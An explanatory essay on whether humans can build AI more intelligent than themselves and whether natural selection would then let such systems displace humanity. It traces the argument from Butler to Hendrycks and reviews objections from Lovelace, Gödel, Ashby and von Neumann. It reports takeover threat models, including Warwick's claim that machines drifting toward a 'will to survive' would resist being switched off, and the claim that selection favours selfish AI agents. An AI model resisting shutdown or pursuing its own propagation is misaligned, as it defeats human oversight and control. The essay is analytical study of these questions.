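# Whether humans can build machines more intelligent than themselves, and whether evolution would then replace humanity with them

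## The argument and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought when people do them. Since the nineteenth century, some writers have argued that machines will one day replace humanity through evolution by natural selection, the same process that produced humanity. The argument has two steps: humans can build AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and natural selection, which keeps whatever is best at persisting, will eventually replace humans with those systems, even if neither the builders nor the machines want this.

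In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Humans can build systems more intelligent than themselves.
2. Natural selection will act on those systems.
3. It will favour systems that are more intelligent and that serve their own propagation.
4. Systems fitter than humans will displace them and not live alongside them.
5. Nothing will stop the process for good.

People can accept some of these premises and reject others, but the conclusion needs all five, so it is harder to establish than the two-step version suggests. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Even if one of the premises is false, AI could still wipe out humans through a war or an accident in which selection played no part.

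### What the terms mean

Intelligence, in this argument, is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks. A system exceeds its makers when it does better than they do, which means little until someone names the tasks. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) estimated that the average computer of his day was a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving through the world. The comparison also depends on which people the machine has to beat, since a system that outperforms any single engineer may still fall short of the thousands of people whose work went into it.

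Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when its members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, whoever or whatever sets those rates. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these minimal requirements as variation, heredity and differences in fitness, none of which requires genes or even life. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023), the best-known modern statement of the argument, illustrates this with web browsers. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator could show little more than static pages. Google's Chrome had tabs, video, pop-up blocking and extensions, and it spread, with each version building on the code of the last. Microsoft's Internet Explorer became known as slow and unsafe, lost its users and reached its final version in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying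 technology as Chrome. Users' individual choices determined which browsers survived, without anyone deciding the overall outcome.

Fitness is the rate at which a variant spreads or stays in use, not a measure of its quality or intelligence. Internet Explorer, for example, had an advantage for years because users could not remove it and some websites worked only in that browser. A trait is selfish if it helps its bearer propagate at others' expense, whether or not anything intends this. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without malice, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and the fluke inside it.

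Displacement in premise 4 could mean three things. Humans could die out. They could survive but lose control, so that AI systems decide what happens to them, much as people now decide what happens to horses. Or they could lose their economic and political influence, because nobody needs their labour or has to consider their wishes any longer. Writers who seem to agree about the future often have different kinds of displacement in mind.

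### Samuel Butler's two answers

The argument is nearly as old as the theory of evolution. The English writer Samuel Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) while farming sheep in New Zealand. In December 1862 he published a dialogue explaining the book in the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin recommended the dialogue to an editor for giving "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. On 13 June 1863 the *Press* printed Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius", which is reprinted in his posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

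Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were already building it. He traced machines from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, and noted that animals and plants had changed slowly by comparison. He wrote that engineers were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day be to them what intellect had been to humans. In his version of premise 2, usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection played among living things. In a footnote he compared the prompt work of "human selection" with the slower and surer work of nature, using a tobacco pipe as his example. The little knob under the bowl had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the heat off the table, and had since shrunk to a useless remnant. Later writers similarly distinguish human-directed selection, in which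 people decide which systems to copy, from undirected selection, in which no one does.

Butler predicted that humans would survive, becoming to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably be better off for it. The machines would treat them kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their young. This dependence would last until machines had reproductive organs of their own, which Butler thought might well happen, "inasmuch as man's interest lies in that direction". He ended by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, it would prove that humanity's servitude had already begun.

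Butler's argument contains four of the five premises in some form. It leaves out the half of premise 3 about selfishness, since his machines have no ambition or avarice and rule benevolently.

Two years later Butler argued the opposite. On 29 July 1865, four weeks after he published an enlarged version of the letter in a London paper, the *Press* published his "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's study"). In it he rejected the view of "a previous correspondent", meaning himself, and wrote that it was a mistake to "animalise" machines and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind". He described machines as limbs that people add to their own bodies. In his account, an umbrella is an organ, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He called man a "vertebrate machinate mammal" who evolves through machines.

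In the essay, selection still operates, but it now acts on a person together with his machines. Butler concluded, with some relish, that the chief varieties of the human race were the rich and the poor, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, were the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. On this view machines cannot displace humanity, though people with many machines may well outdo people with few.

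Butler put both positions into *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. Three chapters present "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that led to the destruction. Its fictional author argues that anyone observing the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it. Consciousness arose anyway, so the dullness of present machines proves little about future ones. He does not fear existing machines, but he does fear "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", and he would not put much trust in any machine's moral sense.

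He also argues against the idea of machines as limbs. When one locomotive whistles and another backs away, the second moves because its driver heard the whistle. Without the driver, it would not respond. But he asks whether machines might one day do the hearing themselves. A limb acts only when its owner moves it, so the comparison holds only as long as a person operates the machine.

*Erewhon* also presents the opposing argument. Butler's preface to the revised edition of 1901 recalls a second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view" and became the basis of a discussion in the book. In that discussion, another Erewhonian writer answers the first by calling machines extra limbs. The first writer's view wins, but the civil war over it is said to have killed half the population. The war bears on premise 5 because the country's Professors of Inconsistency and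 Evasion insisted that the enemies of machinery use every known advance in warfare, and the fighting also produced several new weapons.

It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed. Reviewers took the chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition and hinted that he had been parodying a different book, as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". Whether the premises are true does not depend on what he believed, but the phrase is a useful warning, because comparisons such as calling a knob on a pipe a rudimentary organ cannot establish what machines will do.

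### From Moravec to Hendrycks

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, replaced the analogy with a mechanism. He wrote in 1991 that humans have two forms of heredity: biological, carried by DNA, and cultural, passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. Cultural heredity changes far faster, but it still depends on humans to carry it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would evolve without human biology. He called this a "genetic takeover", after which "our DNA will find itself out of a job". In 1991 he predicted that robots able to replace people in every essential task, including company management and research, would arrive after 2050. He expected humans to keep the earth while the machines spread through the rest of the universe, and he was content with that.

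In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a British researcher in robotics and cybernetics, called a machine takeover all but inevitable, though he did not welcome it. He argued that commercial incentives drive automation and that arms races reward weapons that act on their own. He also supplied the half of premise 3 that Butler had lacked. Machines may start with no wish to rule, he argued, but among those that modify themselves, the ones that drift towards a "will to survive" are more likely to resist being switched off. His critics repeated the argument of Butler's other essay, perhaps without knowing it. John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, wrote that "we use the machines; they don't use us", and two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, described machines as man-made human organs.

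The inventor Ray Kurzweil used evolution mainly to support premise 1. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he argued that evolution works so slowly that its intelligence is barely above zero, yet it produced humans, who are far more intelligent. He concluded that a maker can be less intelligent than what it makes, and that humans should expect to build machines more intelligent than themselves. He did not expect these machines to displace humanity, because he thought humans and computers would merge by the end of the twenty-first century. But a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil made the computer scientist Bill Joy uneasy. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

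Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, gave the argument its present form. He applied it to companies and armed forces that compete by adopting AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, whereas Moravec had written about culture in general. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His main concern is loss of control. Evolutionary biologists have since taken up the subject, and in April 2026 a team including researchers from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary warned that "evolvable AI", systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge.

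### Selection and progress

This argument resembles a much older belief that living things form a ladder from low to high, that evolution moves life up the ladder, and that humanity is the highest rung so far. On that view, a more intelligent successor is the next rung, and its arrival needs no further explanation.

Darwin's theory does not place species on a ladder of progress, but the early texts show traces of one. In 1863 Butler imagined the machines as free from sin and sorrow, the height of all that the best human could aspire to, and in his footnote he claimed that nature makes no mistakes in the long run. Moravec wrote of a "worthy successor". Yet Butler's own dialogue of 1862 shows that fitness depends on circumstances. When settlers brought cats to New Zealand, the cats multiplied and the once plentiful quail dwindled. The cats were fitter in that place at that time, but Butler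 pointed out that they would face famine once the quail and larks were gone.

The modern argument does not rely on the assumption that evolution moves upward. Hendrycks notes in the caption to a diagram of evolution in several domains, from organisms to browsers, that the arrow indicates time and not necessarily superiority. Without that assumption, a defender of premise 3 must show that intelligence raises fitness in the particular setting where people and firms choose, copy and discard AI systems. Selection does not favor intelligence in general, since bacteria have flourished for billions of years without a brain. Even if all five premises were true, it would not follow that the successors were better than the humans they replaced.

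### Where the objection about instruments falls

Butler's comparison of machines to limbs and Durant's remark are both versions of the objection that AI is a tool and will remain one. In the current version, people decide which AI systems to copy, so selection favors systems that are useful to people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes from this that AI will not acquire a drive to dominate.

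This objection doesn't affect premise 1, because an instrument can be more intelligent than its owner. Nor does it affect premise 2 if "natural selection" has the broad meaning given above, under which a breeder's preferences can determine rates of spread just as a famine can. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) argues that the process still counts as evolution even though humans will at first decide which systems get computing power. On this broad meaning, the objection challenges the second half of premise 3. For example, centuries of breeding by farmers have produced sheep that grow wool for them. Some writers use "natural selection" only for undirected selection, and in that sense the same objection challenges premise 2.

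Either way, the objection depends on people continuing to choose. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) accepts that human control can influence how AI evolves but denies that it can guarantee that systems will serve human interests once that control ends. This reply moves the dispute to premise 5. If the objection holds, the meaning of premise 4 also changes, because the fittest systems would be the ones people had found most useful.

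## Arguments that nothing can build something more intelligent than itself

Many people reject the first premise, that humans can build systems more intelligent than themselves, as obviously impossible. Most of what people make can do less than they can. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, observes in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation* that puppets cannot breathe and statues do not reproduce, and that such experience makes it feel natural that something is lost between a maker and what it makes. People accept that a calculator beats its designers at arithmetic, but a machine with more general ability than its makers seems to need intelligence from nowhere.

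Philosophers, mathematicians and programmers have turned this feeling into arguments. If one of them were sound, the argument that machines would replace humanity would fail at its first premise, and nobody would need to study particular machines to refute it.

### Descartes and Lovelace

René Descartes wrote in the third of his *Meditations* (1641) that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. He used this principle in a proof of God's existence. He found in himself the idea of an infinitely perfect being, judged that a finite mind could not have produced it unaided, and concluded that an infinite being had put it there. Applied to machines, the principle would mean that engineers cannot give a machine more intelligence than they have.

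Descartes's own version of the principle does not support this. He recognised only a few grades of reality. An infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a finite substance has more than its properties, such as its shape. Dull and brilliant minds are both finite substances, so the principle does not rule out a dull mind producing a brilliant one.

The word "total" also limits what the principle can prove. Critics whose objections Descartes printed with the *Meditations* pointed to flies and plants, which people then believed sun, rain and earth could generate, although living things seemed nobler than lifeless matter. Descartes replied that if animals had any perfection missing from sun, rain and earth, then these were not the animals' total cause. This reply saves the principle, but the principle then can't show that engineers are unable to build a machine more intelligent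 than themselves, because the machine's total cause also includes its materials, the laws of physics and everything it encounters after it leaves the workshop.

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her remark became an argument that the person who writes a program has already settled everything the computer will produce, because the computer follows the program step by step.

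Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had set out the theory of general-purpose computers, answered Ada Lovelace's objection in 1950. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection rested on a false assumption, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who understands a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win, yet people played for centuries without knowing the answer. Likewise, a programmer can determine a machine's output without knowing what it will be, and only knowing it would keep the machine from outdoing him.

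Turing also asked how people could be sure that their own original work had not grown out of what their teachers taught them. If depending on earlier instruction means that a machine cannot be original, then its programmer cannot be original either.

A program can also learn, rather than only give prepared answers. Creative Computing (1977) explained that a learning program would make a computer's behaviour depend on its surroundings and on its own diagnosis of its failures. The magazine argued that it is therefore wrong to conclude that a computer can behave no more intelligently than its programmer.

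### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960 the journal *Science* carried a dispute about Lovelace's claim, this time with a working example. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

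Wiener's evidence was a checkers program from IBM. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and adjusted those weights using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener conceded that the program used only a fixed list of features and played the end game clumsily, but its opponents found its tactics and its weighting of strategy original.

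Wiener's second argument was about speed. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but warned that this understanding might come too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine can therefore escape its owner's control without being more intelligent than he is. In a later interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people.

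Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer whom the checkers program had beaten, disagreed. In his reply of 16 September 1960, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

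Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel's denial was about where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener's thesis was about how well a machine performs and whether people can follow it in time. Samuel could hardly deny that his program outplayed him. Since intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals, Wiener was right about checkers, and a single game is enough to refute the claim that a machine can never outdo its programmer at anything. Samuel's point about purposes still stands, and it matters for the later objection that AI remains an instrument. But the bottle factory example shows that "subsidiary intentions" can still do a lot of damage.

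Samuel kept to his view, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". He also noted that in 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited compared with the brain, and criticised him for the opposite mistake of taking a difficult task for an impossible one.

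### Whether a mind can understand itself

According to a saying usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The underlying argument is that nobody can improve on a mind without understanding it, and that understanding a mind means holding a model of it. A complete model of one's own mind would fill the whole mind, leaving no room to think about the model. Greater intelligence would not help, because a more complex mind also has more to model.

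Part of this argument is false, because a system can contain a complete description of itself. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) go further and construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine. They rely on Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the theory of computation, which guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own description.

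People can build something without understanding all of it, and the larger mistake is to assume otherwise. Thousands of people can build a system together when each understands only one part and the rest is written down. An engineer can also understand a learning process without understanding what it produces, just as farmers bred better sheep for centuries without knowing about genes. If the saying is right about the brain, people may build minds they do not understand, which is worrying but does not prove that building them is impossible.

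### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine can check every proof. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to write a sentence, G(F), that amounts to the statement that F does not prove G(F). If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

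The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (in a paper of 1961) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (in books of 1989 and 1994) used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a computer:

1. Any computer that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the computer cannot prove G(F).
3. A human mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the computer cannot, whichever computer one picks.

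If this were right, no computer could match people in every respect, and people might conclude that no computer could surpass them.

The third step is the weak one. The mathematician can see only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and a formal system of the usual kind can also prove that conditional statement. To conclude that G(F) is true, he has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish that for a system rich enough to capture everything a mathematician can prove. Turing had made a similar reply in 1950, when he pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that mathematicians had proved for every particular machine.

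The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." The sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that does not show that everyone else is cleverer than Lucas.

Penrose later offered a version in which a mathematician knows both that his reasoning is sound and that it is equivalent to F, which leads to a contradiction. It follows that nobody can know both things at once. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had reached a similar conclusion in 1967, that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one.

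Even a successful version of the argument would barely weaken the first premise. A machine that failed on its own Gödel sentence but did better than people at science, business and war would still be more intelligent in the sense that matters here. Penrose also objected only to computers. He thought the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he allowed that people might one day build devices that use them too.

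Gödel's theorem provides a counterexample to the idea that a system cannot produce a stronger one. Given a formal system F, a simple program can write down its Gödel sentence, G(F), and add it to F as a new axiom. If F is consistent, the enlarged system proves everything F proves, and also G(F), which F cannot prove. A computer that can prove only what F proves can therefore specify a stronger theorem-prover, although it cannot prove that the new system is consistent.

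### The limit on complexity

Descartes's principle resembles a theorem in algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s. In this theory, the complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because a program that prints it has to contain essentially the whole record.

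Suppose a program p, given an input y, prints x. Then

K(x) ≤ length of p + length of y + a small overhead.

The proof is that p and y together are already a way of printing x, so the shortest way cannot be longer, apart from the few bits that mark where the program ends and the input begins. If we treat the maker as the program and the machine's blueprint as the output, the blueprint cannot be much more complex than the maker and everything the maker has taken in combined.

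The theorem is true, but K measures how hard something is to describe, not what it can do. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game needs only a few pages of code and would play perfectly if it had enough time, while a list of a million random moves is far more complex but useless. A maker can therefore build something simpler than itself that performs a task better than the maker does.

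The measure also leaves out time. If a short program must run for a century to print an answer, the answer adds almost nothing to the program's complexity, but someone who already has the answer is a century ahead of someone who has only the program. Turing's point about consequences applies here too.

A maker also gains information he did not have before when he rolls dice, as does a machine when it plays games or reads after it is built.

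### Ashby's two papers

The English psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had worked with this idea since 1952, when he published the paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" He wanted to know whether a machine could show more design than its designer had put into it, not whether it could win by trying every continuation faster than a person could.

According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, Ashby held that a machine can be more intelligent than its designer if the designer arranges for it to use information from its own experience. On this view, the true designer is the person together with the environment. The editor adds that the argument from design, a traditional proof of God's existence, relies on the supposedly self-evident truth that nothing can build something more intelligent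 than itself.

Ashby's second paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), explains how a designer with limited ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond him. Ashby began by arguing that producing ideas is easy. A child who doodles long enough will write cos²x + sin²x = 1. The formula has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, there are about 2⁷³ possibilities. He calculated that the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, spell out the formula more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is no mathematician, because he will just as readily write cos²x + sin²x = 2. With training he produces fewer formulas, and Ashby held that intelligence consists of this selectiveness.

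One objection is that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Ashby compared people who make this objection to a medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys and concluded that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. But a stoker can power a whole factory by shovelling coal. This does not violate conservation of energy, because his effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

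Selection can also work in two stages. In one of Ashby's examples, a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates out the stones for him. In the other, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The man's one-bit choice has directed a selection more than fifteen times as large.

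Ashby had built a device that worked this way, the homeostat. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle, and a mechanism that stayed at rest only while all four needles were stable at the centre. If a bystander changed the settings, the mechanism switched to new ones from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until the needles settled again. Ashby had specified the condition for success without working out which combinations would meet it.

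A maker therefore only has to recognise a solution, or build something that recognises it, not produce one. Many problems allow this. For example, testing a key in a lock is much easier than cutting the right key from a blank.

Picking one of N equally likely candidates supplies log₂ N bits of selection. A person who judges one candidate a minute for eight hours judges 480, which supplies about 9 bits. A machine that judges a million a second judges 86.4 billion in a day, which supplies about 36 bits. The person can expect to find a good candidate in a day if about one in 480 is good, and the machine can do so if only about one in 86 billion is.

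The same figures show why speed alone is a poor method. The machine examines 180 million times as many candidates but gains only 27 bits. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Checking every combination at one per second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long, and checking a million per microsecond would barely change that. But if each component can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, and at one per second they take little more than a day.

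The person judging 480 candidates could benefit in the same way. If a design has 48 independent parts with ten options each, 480 judgements are enough to pick the best of 10⁴⁸ designs, which amounts to about 159 bits of selection. The fast machine, judging whole designs one by one, would need far longer than the age of the universe to find it. In the ideal case, each judgement halves the number of remaining designs and so supplies a full bit.

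Real problems fall between these extremes. Ashby thought that many social and economic problems could be broken into parts at least sometimes, and that models, earlier knowledge and the smoothness of natural processes would shorten the search further. He claimed only that the method might work and that the enormous upper bound was not enough reason to dismiss it.

The weak point in Ashby's argument is that success must be recognisable. His example of a goal was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, but a police state could meet those conditions. Other goals, such as good government over fifty years, take so long to check that selection by results would be hopelessly slow. *The legend of John Henry's cerebellum*, an essay on Ashby's paper, argues that everything depends on how efficiently the judge can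 tell good from bad. It predicts that managing large organisations will remain intractable for AI because human brains are so good at spotting what is wrong. That forecast is about particular methods, and it does not undermine Ashby's conclusion for tasks in which people can tell success from failure or real-world results show the difference.

Ashby did recognise a different kind of limit. He wrote in *What is an intelligent machine?* that people can make machines as intelligent as they please, but that neither machines nor people can be more intelligent than their powers of receiving and processing information allow. This limit does not depend on how clever the machine's builder was.

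### Von Neumann's threshold

Unlike Ashby, who dealt with machines that find answers, the mathematician John von Neumann dealt with machines that build other machines. He discussed them in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann began with two statements that each seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that living things have descendants more elaborate than themselves, since today's organisms come from much simpler ones. The second is that complication should fall with every generation, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of it and instructions for putting it together.

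By "complication" von Neumann meant something like the potential to do things, and he admitted that the idea was vague. To make progress he imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, muscles and switches. It has three units:

- A constructor, A, reads the description of any automaton and builds it from the parts, using up the description as it goes.
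- A copier, B, turns one description into two.
- A controller, C, runs the copier, then the constructor, then attaches the remaining description to the new automaton and cuts the pair loose.

Given a description of A + B + C, the machine builds a second A + B + C and attaches a copy of the description to it, so the machine has reproduced itself. It uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't need to contain an endless series of further descriptions.

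If the machine is next given a description of A + B + C + D, where D is any other device, its offspring will have a D that the parent lacked. The parent already carried the description of D, so the offspring's D did not come from nothing. A random change in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but a random change in the description of D produces offspring with a modified device, D′, which they pass on to their own offspring. The new information comes from chance, so the result is consistent with the limit on complexity.

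Von Neumann concluded that automata with fewer than a certain number of parts can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above that threshold can build their equals or superiors, in a process that, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple part. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university course notes, he was mainly looking for the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires, not just the ability to copy, since crystals also reproduce in a sense but never become more complex.

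The threshold makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it. In an unfinished manuscript he worked on in 1952 and 1953, von Neumann promised to show that automata can build other automata and reproduce themselves. He was more cautious about whether they can progress from less efficient to more efficient types, a question he thought required a clearer definition of efficiency first.

Humans pass von Neumann's test in the sense that they reproduce and evolve, but designing a better mind may have a higher threshold. Kelly points out that a frog cannot invent a mind superior to its own, and a chimpanzee probably cannot either. He argues that people assume humans can largely because they can vaguely imagine such a mind. When he wrote, he saw only one promising sign, which was that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

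His doubt is reasonable in principle, because von Neumann's lectures don't establish whether humans are above or below that higher threshold. The evidence has to come from what people actually build. Zhang and colleagues propose a comparable threshold for AI systems that improve themselves without help, which would need an adequate description of their own workings. They judge that current language models fall short of this threshold. However, a model that cannot redesign itself may still surpass its designers.

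### What evolution proves

Kurzweil's example of natural selection is the best evidence against the claim that intelligence can come only from equal or greater intelligence. Natural selection has no understanding and no plan, yet it produced humans, and one such case is enough to refute the claim. The claim can be defended only by saying that some greater mind guided evolution or that intelligence was somehow present in the universe from the start. In the second case, engineers can presumably draw on the same source.

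Moravec had already gone further in 1976. He thought animal intelligence should give engineers confidence that machines could be intelligent, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers made the inference explicit in 2010, arguing that since evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably do so too, before long.

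This second step is much less secure. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two defenses of it. One is that if blind evolution produced intelligence, doing so cannot be extremely hard for clever engineers. This relies on optimism about engineers that evolution's success does not itself support. The other is that engineers could run evolution again on a computer.

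They estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation was. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do 10¹⁶. Even a century of improvement at the usual pace would not have closed the gap.

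Engineers could avoid much of this effort. Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, and much of its selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep recurring. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the effort by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth seems to tell us nothing about how likely it was to evolve, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did. This would be true even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

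How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the group of observers. You would be certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101.

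Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing it brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because that view implies many more observers like us. This would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, which some people take as a reason to reject the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily or is nearly impossible to evolve.

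The selection effect guarantees that observers find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages, so those lineages can still provide evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, which are also only distantly related to humans, show comparable abilities. Memory and tool use, at least, do not seem to have required extraordinary luck once that wormlike ancestor existed.

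This leaves room for luck both earlier and later. All these animals inherited neurons from their common ancestors, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. No other surviving species has reached the human level, although this may be because humans became the dominant tool-users and drove their closest rivals to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under self-sampling the evidence is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But it rules out many of the ways that could have been true, so it should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

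The record of evolution also stops at the human level, so it cannot show how much higher intelligence could go. But even if the human brain was a fluke that happened once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, engineers do not need the same luck, because they have billions of working brains to study.

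## How machines come to surpass their builders, and whether the gains compound

Engineers have borrowed little from brains beyond the idea of a network of simple connected units. The machines that surpass their builders have mostly done so by four methods, often combined: searching through possibilities, playing against themselves, practising on problems with checkable answers, and pooling what many imperfect teachers know. The first three rely on Ashby's point that a builder can set a test for success without knowing what will pass it.

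### Search

A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth. It scores the positions at the end of each line with a formula, which may do little more than count pieces. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move, until it has a score for each of its current legal moves.

A beginner could write a formula that scores a chess position by counting the pieces, and a program can apply that formula to positions several moves ahead. This lets it detect a trap that takes its queen in four moves, which a beginner who counts only the pieces now on the board can miss. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, though none of its engineers could have seriously challenged him at chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second.

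Searching further ahead soon requires a great deal of computation. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ positions, which would have taken Deep Blue about 160 days. Programs therefore skip unpromising lines, and their strength depends increasingly on how well they can tell which lines to skip.

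### Self-play

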